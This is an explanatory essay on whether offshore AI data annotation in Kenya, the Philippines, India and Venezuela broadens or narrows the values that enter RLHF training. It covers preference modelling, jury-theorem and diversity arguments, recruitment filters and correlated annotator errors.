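# Does Offshore Annotation Broaden the Values in AI Training or Create a New Demographic Skew?

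## How paid workers' judgments enter AI training

Companies that build AI systems pay large numbers of people, called annotators, to label data and judge what the systems produce. Some outline cars in photographs, while others read two chatbot answers and mark the better one. Offshore annotation is this work done in lower-income countries, including Kenya, the Philippines, India and Venezuela, for developers based mainly in the United States, Europe or China. Some of the judgments annotators make, called value inputs, concern what is good, harmful, offensive or preferable, and training can pass these on to a model with users all over the world.

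People disagree about how offshoring annotation affects the range of values in AI training. Some think it brings in people whom earlier American groups of annotators left out. Others think it replaces one narrow group with another that is English-speaking, young, urban, educated and short of money. Still others think annotators' own values hardly matter, because annotators apply rules that the developer wrote. Choosing among these views requires some knowledge of what happens to an annotator's choice after she makes it.

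### From one comparison to a trained model

The best-known way for people's judgments to shape a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people preferred. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to answer questions, because after its initial training on internet text it only continues whatever text it receives. Next, the developer collects human comparisons of outputs and uses them to train a separate reward model to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

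Suppose a woman tells a language model that her father is ill and wants her to turn down a job abroad, and she asks whether she should go. The model produces two answers. Answer A tells her that the career is hers to choose and suggests paying for a carer. Answer B tells her to think first about what she owes her father and suggests asking the employer for a delay. An annotator in Nairobi reads both and picks B. She may be able to rate how strongly she prefers it (Lambert describes five- and eight-point scales), but developers commonly reduce the rating to "B over A" before training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting record, which usually holds the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The record does not include the annotator's reasons or any information about who she is.

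The reward model gives each answer a number, its reward. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links those numbers to choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A's reward is one point higher and 88 per cent if it is two points higher. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would change no prediction, because only the difference matters.

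Training then penalises the reward model for giving a low probability to the annotator's choice. Suppose the model initially scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.2. The formula gives B a 31 per cent chance of winning, but the annotator chose B. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to her choice, here −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise B's score relative to A's, and by the time B leads by 0.8, the penalty has fallen to about 0.37. Developers repeat this over many comparisons, after which the reward model can score answers to prompts that no annotator saw. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what developers have published about their methods, counts roughly 160,000 pairs in the data that Anthropic released from its early work and about 1.4 million for Meta's Llama 2.

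In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. If enough annotators made the same choice as the one in Nairobi, the finished model's answers will lean towards family duty when somebody in Ohio asks about a sick parent. Some developers train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and many now use AI feedback, in which a model makes some of the comparisons instead of a person.

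The make-up of the group starts to matter when annotators disagree. Suppose ten people judge the two answers and seven choose B. The reward gap that best fits their choices is ln(7/3), or about 0.85 in B's favour. The gap would be the same whether all ten waver and each choose B seven times in ten, or seven firmly believe that family comes first and three firmly believe the opposite, so a developer can't distinguish these cases from a single score. If the developer had hired ten different people and only three had chosen B, the gap would be just as large in favour of the other answer.

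*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic"; it is useful because it gives a simple penalty to minimise. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many evaluators produces a score that depends on how the developer sampled people and combined their choices, not a neutral "human preference". *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the labels as samples from a population's preferences, which is a reasonable way to set up the mathematics but leaves open which population that is.

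### How much judgment a task needs

Most annotation, unlike the question about the sick father, doesn't depend on the annotator's moral outlook. If a company that makes driving software needs a car outlined in a street photograph, there is a correct outline, and a devout annotator and an atheist will draw more or less the same one. Some cases are harder. *Humans in the AI loop*, Privacy International's explainer on the industry, mentions the question of whether a shirt reflected in a mirror counts as an item of clothing, but one line in the instructions settles that.

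Checking a fact also requires some knowledge and a view about which sources to trust. Workers' values enter in marginal cases, such as claims about a disputed war or a contested election. Comparison data can be factual too. Lambert points out that in mathematics a developer can automatically label a correct solution "preferred" and a wrong one "rejected", so a preference dataset may contain many labels that don't reflect anyone's preference.

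An annotator labeling hate speech has to decide whether a joke about an ethnic group demeans its members or merely teases them. A written policy narrows her choice, but she still needs to understand slang and have some sense of what people around her find tolerable. Annotators also compare pairs of answers to moral questions, which have no answer key. An annotator's choice shows only which of the two answers she prefers, and she might dislike both.

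Tasks don't always fit neatly on this scale, because one that looks purely descriptive can have a value choice built into its categories. Okolo and Tano (2024), in *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market*, give the example of annotators who must label people's race using American classifications that make little sense where the annotators live. The client who wrote the list of categories makes that value choice, regardless of who applies the labels.

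Much offshore annotation appears to consist of tasks like outlining cars, which require little moral judgment. Sama, an annotation company, employs over 3,000 people in Kenya, according to Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that scores working conditions. They label and check data and evaluate models for clients in fields such as driverless vehicles, retail, agriculture and robotics. A companion assessment by Fairwork (2025) covers a centre in Imus, near Manila, where the annotation company Appen had about 1,400 data workers in September 2024. Their tasks ranged from labelling photographs of bags and shoes to moderating explicit content. Neither assessment gives the share of staff on each kind of task, so the claim about offshore work in general is an inference from the client list and these examples. Sama's headcount should therefore not be treated as the number of people contributing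 moral judgments.

RLHF, by contrast, can use few workers. Chalkidis reports that OpenAI used about 40 contractors in total for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for the method. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine could yield 36 comparisons. The number of workers is the wrong measure of their influence on a model's values, because forty people ranking answers may contribute more value judgments than a building full of people outlining cars.

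### How the work reaches Kenya, the Philippines, India and Venezuela

Developers rarely hire annotators in these countries themselves. They contract with vendors, which supply the labour. Some vendors employ annotators in offices known as delivery centres, as Sama does in Nairobi and Appen does in Imus. Others post tasks on online platforms for freelancers to do from home. Appen does both, and claims a remote "crowd" of over a million in addition to its office staff. Scale AI, whose clients have included OpenAI and Meta, reached freelancers through its subsidiary Remotasks, which recruited in Kenya and later left the country. Annotators in Venezuela have also worked through platforms, against on-screen timers. In India, the channels include Karya, which former Microsoft researchers launched in 2021 to bring data work to rural Indians, and a managed-services provider that supplies about one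 per cent of Sama's workforce.

Lambert, who writes as a buyer of such data, describes a process in which the developer and vendor first agree on instructions, often long documents full of corner cases. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. The developer therefore receives many labels but has no particular need to know who made them.

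Annotators often do not know which developer they are working for. Privacy International, drawing on a 2023 investigation by The Verge, describes Kenyan annotators who did not know that Remotasks belonged to Scale AI and who worked on projects with names like "Pillbox Bratwurst". Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive big tech should be held accountable* reports that gig workers in Africa unknowingly helped a US military unit by doing tasks for Appen.

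AI developers publish little about their annotators. Chalkidis examined six families of models and found good detail on the use of human feedback for only three (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama), all of it in early releases from 2022 and 2023. Later reports contain little or nothing about how the companies chose their annotators. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked developers about roughly a hundred things, including where the people behind their main sources of human-made data live and how they are paid. The average score across all indicators fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but part of the drop may come from changes to many of the indicators and the addition of new companies.

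Chalkidis allows that trade secrecy may explain why developers disclose so little about annotation, but leans towards more ordinary explanations: developers turned their attention to reasoning and agents, the procedure was no longer new enough to write up, and models took over more of the judging. Lambert gives more weight to commercial reasons. Leading labs regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to release it. Chalkidis's preferred explanations would account for brief descriptions of method, but they account less well for the failure to say where annotators live, which a developer could do in one sentence.

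A few details about developers' annotators do become public. AFP (2025) reported that Anthropic works with the vendor Surge AI and requires a minimum of $16 an hour for data labellers. Privacy International gives a figure of about $2 for some Kenyan annotators, which suggests that findings about one developer's annotators may not apply to another's. Researchers who interview annotators learn who they are but can rarely tell which model they helped train, and developers' reports on their models usually don't describe the annotators.

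### Diverse, representative, skewed

An annotator pool is everyone whose labels go into a dataset. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes diversity from representativeness, two properties that people often want from a pool and tend to conflate. A pool is diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, and representative if its make-up roughly matches that of some population. Demographic skew is how far the pool differs from a stated population on a trait such as age, education, language or income.

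A pool of annotators can be diverse and still unrepresentative. Suppose a pool of ten has three Kenyans, three Filipinos, two Indians and two Venezuelans. Half are women, and between them they have seven mother tongues and four religions. All ten are under 35 and hold a degree. If only one in ten adults across those four countries has a degree, the pool is highly unrepresentative of them in education. Adding a Colombian graduate and a Nigerian graduate would make the pool more diverse without making it any more representative in education.

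Whether this does any harm depends on whether graduates judge differently from other people. In the example of the sick father, if 70 per cent of graduates and 40 per cent of everyone else prefer answer A, the one about her career, the ten graduates will split about seven to three for A. A pool that matched the four countries would choose A only 43 per cent of the time (a tenth of 70 plus nine tenths of 40), so a reward model trained on its choices would learn to rank B higher. If graduates and non-graduates both chose A 60 per cent of the time, the same skew would make no difference to this question. A skewed pool is therefore a reason to test for an effect on judgment, but doesn't establish one.

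Even a representative pool can miss small minorities. A minority that makes up two per cent of a population will usually have no members in a representative pool of ten. Coyne suggests that the right ideal depends on what the developer wants to learn. A pool meant to estimate what a community thinks should match that community, while one meant to catch harms that only some people are placed to notice should include those people, whatever their numbers.

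The claim that annotators are skewed is incomplete without a comparison group. People arguing about offshoring use four different comparisons, often without saying which one they mean.

Compared with the earlier American pool, the ten invented annotators add nationalities and languages but differ little in schooling. In Anthropic's 2022 work, by Chalkidis's account, every annotator lived in the United States and over 70 per cent had a degree. That pool reflects Anthropic's practice better than the industry's, since most of OpenAI's annotators that year already lived outside the United States. The ten look young and very highly educated next to their compatriots. A developer might care more about whether they resemble the model's users, but outsiders can hardly check, since Wan and colleagues list data on how people use the models among the things companies disclose least. Compared with humanity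 as a whole, the ten lack anyone from China, anyone old, and anyone who left school at twelve.

The same group of offshore annotators can both broaden the pool and create a new skew, depending on whom they are compared with. People who say offshoring broadens the pool are usually comparing them with American annotators, while people who say it creates a new skew are usually comparing them with their compatriots or with humanity as a whole.

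## The case that offshoring broadens whose judgments count

The argument that offshore annotation brings a wider range of human judgment into training has four steps:

1. Without offshoring, the judgments would come from developers' own staff and from American crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.
2. Offshore annotators differ from both groups in nationality, religion, income and experience.
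3. Some of those differences affect what annotators notice and what they prefer.
4. Offshoring therefore widens the range of value inputs, even if the resulting pool represents no population.

Accepting this conclusion requires believing only that a pool with Kenyan annotators contains judgments that would otherwise be missing, not that those annotators represent Kenya.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) used about 65,000 human comparisons to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. They defined a good summary as one they judged good themselves, and hired annotators because they couldn't make all the comparisons on their own. They thought this arrangement unsuitable when people disagree about how a model should behave. In those cases, they wrote, "individuals from groups impacted by the technology should be included" in defining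 good behaviour, and developers should hire them as annotators. A chatbot with users in Nairobi and Manila affects people in both cities, so the recommendation favours hiring there, but it doesn't support hiring Kenyans to outline cars in American streets.

Anthropic's early annotators were all American, but OpenAI's were not. Of the 21 OpenAI annotators who answered a survey by Stiennon and colleagues, fewer than half were American and 30 per cent were Filipino.

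Some vendors deliberately hire from poor communities, which the industry calls impact sourcing. The usual argument for it is economic, that it gives paid work to people who would struggle to find another job. Fairwork reports that Sama presents itself as a "responsible AI" company and holds B Corporation certification, a private label for companies that meet social and environmental standards. Kenya's national AI strategy similarly promotes AI jobs as a remedy for youth unemployment. These claims are about how the work benefits workers, and they could all be true even if the workers never made a moral judgment. Impact sourcing supports the argument for broader value inputs only indirectly, by bringing in people whom ordinary recruiters would pass over.

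### Local knowledge

An annotator's background could affect which answer they prefer when a word has a local meaning. "Madoadoa" is Swahili for spots or stains, but some Kenyans have also used it for members of ethnic groups they regard as outsiders, notably around the violence that followed the 2007 election. Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission listed it as hate speech in 2022. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a campaign slogan about ridding a county of madoadoa. One answer is a cheerful line about cleaning up, and the other is a refusal that explains the word's history. An American annotator who looks the word up may find only "spots" and prefer the cheerful answer. A Kenyan annotator would probably recognise a call to drive people out. An annotator in Caracas would be as likely as the American to miss that meaning.

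Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, describe a case of this kind within the United States, where some models disproportionately mislabel African American English as toxic and others fail to recognise homophobic content as hate speech. They attribute these errors to recruitment that leaves out the people most likely to label such content correctly, and to majority voting that overrules those who are recruited.

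The case supports the idea that missing knowledge can damage a finished system, but it doesn't clearly favour offshoring. An annotator in Manila has probably had less contact with African American English than an annotator in Chicago has. A developer that replaces the American with the Filipino gains someone who can recognise Tagalog insults, but may become worse at recognising American ones. The range of knowledge is sure to grow only if the developer adds offshore annotators and keeps the Americans.

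Standpoint theory, which the philosophers Sandra Harding and Alison Wylie helped to develop, gives a general reason to expect such gaps. People's social position affects what they get the chance to learn, and people with little power often have to understand those above them as well as their own lives. A live-in maid knows her employer's habits and moods, while the employer may know almost nothing about hers. Harding argued that researchers should therefore start from the lives of marginalised people, because this exposes assumptions that better-off people have no reason to question. Wylie stressed that marginalised people don't gain such insight automatically and that members of a group don't necessarily think alike.

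Fazelpour and Fleisher apply this caution to AI, distinguishing membership of a marginalised group from the standpoint that members may develop. A graduate from a gated suburb of Nairobi may know less about police harassment than a street trader does, though both count as Kenyan in a vendor's records. A developer that wants to catch overlooked harms would do better to test for the relevant knowledge than to recruit by nationality.

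Developers can also lose this knowledge through the way they collect labels. If three annotators judge the slogans and the developer takes the majority label, two people who don't know the word will outvote the one who does. If they can talk, she can explain it to them. Stiennon and colleagues gave their annotators a shared chat room for difficult comparisons. The researchers also measured how often they agreed with one another, which was about 65 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on difficulty, and about 95 per cent when they had discussed the comparison. But people can agree on a wrong answer, and discussion can spread a confident person's mistake.

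### What the jury theorem requires

Without discussion, a developer might still hope that a large enough pool would get things right by weight of numbers. The mathematics behind this hope is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its conditions. A group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and *p* is greater than one half. Whether one member is right is statistically independent of whether any other is. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For *n* members it is

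$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The sum adds the chances of every result in which more than half the members are right. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven 75 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

Independence is the hard condition to meet. People who share a language, a set of concepts or a body of evidence tend to go wrong on the same questions, even when they vote in private. Adding more people like them doesn't average out these correlated errors.

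Suppose that annotators from one country are each right 80 per cent of the time on the 70 per cent of items that are familiar to them, and 20 per cent of the time on the rest. Each is right 62 per cent of the time overall. The majority vote of a huge pool of them will be right on the familiar items and wrong on the others, and hiring more of them won't change that. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) proved a version of the theorem that allows for this kind of limit. Under its more defensible assumptions, large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

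If half the pool now comes from a second country, with a blind spot of the same size that covers different items, the vote splits evenly on anything unfamiliar to one half, because the other half is usually right. The result on those items is random, so the pool is right on the 40 per cent of items familiar to everybody and on half of the remainder, which comes to 70 per cent again. If a third country joins in equal numbers, with a different blind spot, two thirds of the pool will understand any given item and the majority will nearly always be right. The individual annotators are no better than before. The gain comes entirely from their errors not overlapping, which is a good argument for hiring in several countries rather than moving all the work to one.

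The same arithmetic shows why voting fails for "madoadoa". When annotators from only one country know something, the majority outvotes them, just as it corrects them when they are the only ones who don't know it.

Real annotators' judgments are not fully independent. When Stiennon and colleagues used the majority of three labels instead of a single label, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent. With three independent judges, it would have risen to about 81 per cent. The gap is only a rough measure because the researchers' own judgments were an unreliable standard and some comparisons were harder than others. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, so different annotators' judgments were combined only through training the reward model.

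New members can also make a group less accurate. If three people are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. Adding two people who are right 55 per cent of the time lowers that to about 85 per cent. Annotators who know a great deal about Kenyan politics may be the less accurate members when the group is judging a joke about American football.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. There is one for "madoadoa", because how Kenyan readers understand the word is a matter of fact. It's less clear that there is one for whether a woman should turn down a job abroad to look after her father. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem doesn't require universal moral truths, since a standard that a society has already settled would be enough. But a single chatbot's users belong to many societies,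 which haven't settled on the same answer.

Coyne concludes that reducing annotators' votes to a single verdict may be defensible when the votes are evidence about an objective fact. When they are evidence about a community's standards, the developer should keep the proportions, because the split is part of what it wants to know. The jury theorem therefore supports using a varied pool to catch mistakes, but it does not support the claim that such a pool will converge on the right values.

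### Whether diversity beats ability

Defenders of diverse groups often cite a newer result under the slogan "diversity trumps ability". Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each agent was a search rule with three step lengths. It tried its steps in turn, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. In a group, the next agent started where the last one got stuck. With steps of up to 20 places, there were 6,840 possible agents. Over 50 trials, the ten best individual agents reached an average value of 93.5 as a group, while ten agents drawn at random reached 96.1. Hong and Page argue that the random group did better because the best agents resembled one another and so got stuck in the same places.

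They also proved that, with probability one, there are group sizes for which a randomly drawn group of agents outperforms an equally large group of the best agents from a bigger random draw. The theorem assumes that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that every solution except the best can be improved by at least one agent, and that one agent is the best performer.

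In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once repaired. It can be repaired by assuming that no two solutions have the same value, but the result is then trivial because it relies on copies of the same agents. If there are six different agents and unlimited copies of each, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, who together always find the best solution. The best fifty out of 10,000 draws will almost certainly all be copies of the best agent, who by assumption sometimes fails. Employers don't choose between groups like these. Thompson also reran the simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible on Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the median random group. She concluded that the experiment illustrates the benefits of randomness.

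*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) dismisses her mathematical objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, though it grants that her point about randomisation is important. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends the original interpretation and calls for clearer measures of diversity. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the result depends on how random the problem is and warned against interpreting it broadly. The cloning objection rules out using the theorem as hiring advice, however the simulation is interpreted.

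For value inputs, the dispute matters less than the assumption in Hong and Page's model that all agents agree on how good each solution is. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists this first among ten assumptions behind the result. The agents differ only in how they search, whereas annotators who disagree about the sick father disagree about which answer is better. Annotators also don't usually improve on one another's work, as the agents do.

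Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, dropped the assumption of shared standards. In their simulations, scientists with moderately different standards were sometimes more satisfied, each judging by their own standards, than scientists who all had the same ones. Communities with diverse standards gained most when members passed on everything they had found, including approaches they thought poor. An annotator, by contrast, passes on only one choice between two answers that somebody else selected. The Hong–Page result more plausibly applies to red-teaming, in which people look for ways to make a model misbehave, because they can share a goal and build on one another's attempts.

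### Broader than a narrow baseline

The main objection to the case for offshoring is that its standard is very easy to meet. Almost any change would broaden a pool of American graduates, and adding annotators from four countries still leaves out most of the world. Calling the new pool "diverse" can hide how little has changed. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* distinguishes representative diversity from normic diversity, which means difference from whatever group counts as the norm. If Americans are the norm, forty Filipino graduates of the same age are more diverse in the normic sense than forty American ones, even if the Filipinos are just as similar to one another.

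Defenders of offshoring reply that it should be compared with what the developer would otherwise do. A developer that stopped hiring annotators in Kenya would probably hire Americans or have a model judge the responses, rather than recruit a random sample of the world's population. Kenyan annotators add knowledge that an American pool would lack. Whether they broaden the range of judgments compared with using a model depends on whose judgments shaped that model.

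This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks unrepresentative annotators are worse than none, but it is a weaker defence of current practice, because developers partly control what the realistic alternative is. A company that can afford the contracts Lambert describes can ask its vendor for some annotators who are over fifty or don't have degrees. It can also send prompts about Kenyan politics to Kenyans and let them explain their choices. That would cost far less than building a representative world sample and would make better use of the people the company already pays.

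## The case that offshoring replaces one narrow group with another

A developer that moves its annotation from Ohio to Nairobi, Manila, Bengaluru and Caracas gets annotators of four new nationalities, but may gain little other variety. Only some people in each city can get the work, and the conditions for getting it, called selection filters, may be similar across countries. If these filters select the same kind of person everywhere, offshoring replaces a narrow American group with a narrow international one.

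This argument works only if the filters select people whose judgments differ from their compatriots' in a similar way in each country. The new annotators needn't be poor judges or agree with the Americans they replaced.

### The filters in order

Some offshore annotation jobs require fluent English. *AI Writing Evaluator and Trainer*, an advertisement for freelancers in the Philippines from Scale AI's platform Outlier, asks for English at level C1 or above, the second-highest of six levels on the European scale. RWS, a language-services company that also recruits people for AI data work, requires fluent English from applicants in Kenya. Most Kenyans and Filipinos who speak English that well learned it at school, so the requirement favours people with more and better schooling. Other jobs don't have this requirement. Outlier's *Fluent in Tamil?* recruits Indians to read, write and evaluate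 Tamil, although it addresses them in English.

Freelancers also need equipment. RWS requires Kenyan applicants to have a Windows or Mac computer and high-speed internet, which excludes someone whose only device is a phone she shares with her family. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, complained to Computer Weekly that annotators have to invest heavily in education and equipment before they earn a few cents a task. Employees in an office like Sama's presumably don't need their own computers, so the equipment requirement matters mainly for platform work.

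Platforms then screen applicants by degree or entry test. Outlier's Philippine advertisement lists a bachelor's degree, completed or in progress, "at a selective institution" as desirable, and its Indian one also lists university study in the humanities or writing. Neither requires a degree, but if enough graduates apply, a preference can work like a requirement. *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025), a Pulitzer Center investigation of the annotation platform Mindrift, describes a Nigerian woman who spent nearly three months on tests and assessments, then waited another month for work.

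The evidence is weakest for the claim that annotators must be available during the client's working hours. The American working day falls in the Kenyan evening and the Philippine night, and Sama has run night shifts in Nairobi, but Outlier and RWS both advertise flexible hours. On Mindrift, responding quickly seems to matter more than working at particular times. A South African annotator told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that people claimed places on one project by posting elephant emojis, and that those who were too slow missed out. This system favours people who can watch a screen all day over people with another job or a small child.

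Last, annotators have to accept the pay. For English-language work, Outlier advertises an average of $25 an hour in the United States, $8 in the Philippines and $7.50 in India. Tamil work pays up to $5.50. Low rates put off people with better prospects. Kanyugi, who trained recruits for several platforms, told the Pulitzer Center that most received nothing for their first month's work and that perhaps ten in a hundred stayed. Unpaid waiting puts off people who need money immediately, so those who stay probably have enough support to wait but few better prospects.

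Platforms apply much the same conditions in many countries. Between March and July 2025, the Pulitzer Center's reporters collected over 5,770 Mindrift advertisements across 62 countries. They explain in GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype* that these fall into 144 groups with identical requirements and descriptions. Advertisements show whom a company wants to hire, but it may hire different people. Still, at least one early pool of annotators fits the pattern. Chalkidis reports that 53 per cent of InstructGPT's annotators lived in South-East Asia, 75 per cent were under 35 and 90 per cent had a degree.

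### Four nationalities, one kind of person

The table uses invented numbers for a country with 1,000 adults, of whom 100 are young graduates living in cities. It shows how many people from this group and from the rest of the population remain after each of the five filters.

| Filter | Young urban graduates left | Everyone else left | Young urban graduates' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
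| Fluent English | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Computer and steady internet | 72 | 60 | 55% |
| Entry test | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| Free hours | 36 | 6 | 86% |
| Accepts the pay | 18 | 2 | 90% |

Young urban graduates make up a tenth of the country but nine tenths of the pool, even though no filter is based on age or city life. This happens because someone who speaks fluent English is also more likely to own a computer and pass the test. If every filter had cut young urban graduates and everyone else at the same rate, the pool would still have 20 people, but only two would be young urban graduates.

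The filters also make the annotator pools from different countries more alike. With the same pass rates, young urban graduates would make up 81 per cent of the pool from a country where they are 5 per cent of adults, and 97 per cent of the pool from a country where they are 30 per cent. A developer that hired equally from four such countries would get annotators of four nationalities who were mostly young urban graduates.

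Young graduates in Nairobi and Manila may hold quite different views about God, the police and what children owe their parents, even though they belong to the same social type. If nationality shapes judgment more than schooling does, the pool in the example is more varied than its members' similar age and education suggest.

Some evidence suggests that people's preferences differ more within countries than between them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as one for productivity tips, and chose among four answers to each. In most sets, the answers ranged either from traditional to secular values or from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. Preferences varied widely within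 every country, but the range was similar across countries. If that holds generally, hiring the same kind of people in a fifth country adds less variety than hiring different kinds of people in the first four. The researchers suspect that the countries looked alike because the requests were so unpolitical, so the finding may not extend to questions about blasphemy or abortion. The survey also doesn't establish that the differences within countries follow education or class, which the case against offshoring depends on.

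### Why a larger pool doesn't help

A developer might hope to make up for a narrow pool by hiring more people. Suppose it averages *n* annotators' ratings of how offensive a joke is, and each rating has an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average has variance σ²/*n*. If each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the pairs add to the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

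The effective sample size is the number of independent annotators whose average would be equally precise. Setting the expression above equal to σ²/*n*<sub>eff</sub> gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

A correlation of 0.05 is too weak for anyone to notice by comparing two annotators. Yet at that level, 100 annotators provide only as much information as about 17 independent ones, and 1,000 provide as much as about 20. Adding more annotators can't raise the equivalent number above 1/*r*, which is 20 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits "tend to be remarkably low".

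The 0.05 is an illustration, not a measurement of any offshore pool. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effect in language models by having nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. Errors were almost as strongly correlated between models from different developers as between models from the same one, so using several developers did little to vary the panel's mistakes. Established ways of weighting the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy, even when they used the correct answers.

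Human annotators did better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels carried as much information as four to six independent ones, which implies a correlation between about 0.08 and 0.16. That estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it reflects questions that are hard for everybody and can't show whether people of similar background share extra errors. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no effect of correlation in votes from Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. But it measured correlation among votes on the same prompt, and Arena's prompts seldom repeat. It did not test whether similar people share leanings across prompts.

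Correlation makes a pool's average less precise, while a shared bias moves it in the same direction every time a developer recruits in the same way. In the earlier example of the sick father, 70 per cent of graduates preferred the answer about the daughter's career, compared with 43 per cent of all adults in the four countries. In a pool of 20 independent graduates, the share preferring that answer would typically be within about ten points of 70 per cent, and in a pool of 1,000 within one or two. Recruiting more graduates would therefore make the developer more confident in a figure that is 27 points too high.

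This bias equals the share of the population that the filters exclude, multiplied by the gap between the people inside and outside the pool. In the example, it is nine tenths of a 30-point gap, or 27 points. When the filters exclude 98% of adults, as in the table, the bias is nearly the whole gap.

If the developer gave extra weight to the few annotators from outside the dominant group, two people in the table's pool of 20 would have to supply 90 per cent of the answer. Both speak fluent English, have a computer and passed the entry test, so they are hardly typical of the 900 people they would represent.

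Checking whether annotators agree will not reveal the problem either. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that annotators may agree while "applying the same flawed assumptions". A shared bias can raise agreement, so a developer that treats agreement as a sign of quality may rate a biased pool especially highly.

### A few people can supply most of the labels

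The number of annotators in a pool is also a poor guide to how many of them shaped the data. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that most projects used fewer than 100 people. In Anthropic's 2022 work, 20 people gave 80 per cent of the feedback, and in a 2021 OpenAI project, five people gave half. Kirk and colleagues call the result "the tyranny of crowdworker", a phrase from an earlier paper.

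Anthropic's pool had 115 annotators, according to *Cultivating Pluralism*, but 20 of them gave 80 per cent of the labels. One way to account for this imbalance is to square each person's share of the labels, add up the squares and divide one by the total. By this measure, the dataset was no more varied than one to which 31 people contributed equally.

These figures are old, and since Anthropic's annotators were all American, offshoring didn't cause the concentration there. A newer dataset avoided it. *Cultivating Pluralism* collected preferences from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries in 2025. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest 249, so the top 20 people must have supplied less than a tenth of the total. This shows that a developer could avoid such concentration, but the study was a research project designed to capture varied preferences, with pay of $28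 to $90 an hour, so it isn't evidence of what developers usually do.

Work on commercial platforms may be concentrated among fewer people than their membership suggests. Mindrift announced in July 2025 that its online community had reached 10,000 members, but the South African annotator told the Pulitzer Center that she mostly saw "the same few names" getting tasks. Although this is one person's impression, it is a reason not to treat a vendor's headcount as the number of people whose judgments reach a model.

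### When nationality makes someone a fair sample

Political theorists have long argued over whether people who resemble a group can represent it. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin used the term "descriptive representation" for the idea that a legislature should resemble the nation. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) notes that she tied representativeness to this kind of resemblance. But the resemblance is always incomplete, so someone has to decide which characteristics count. A Kenyan annotator shares a nationality with other Kenyans but may not share their age, their schooling or their opinion of the answer she is judging.

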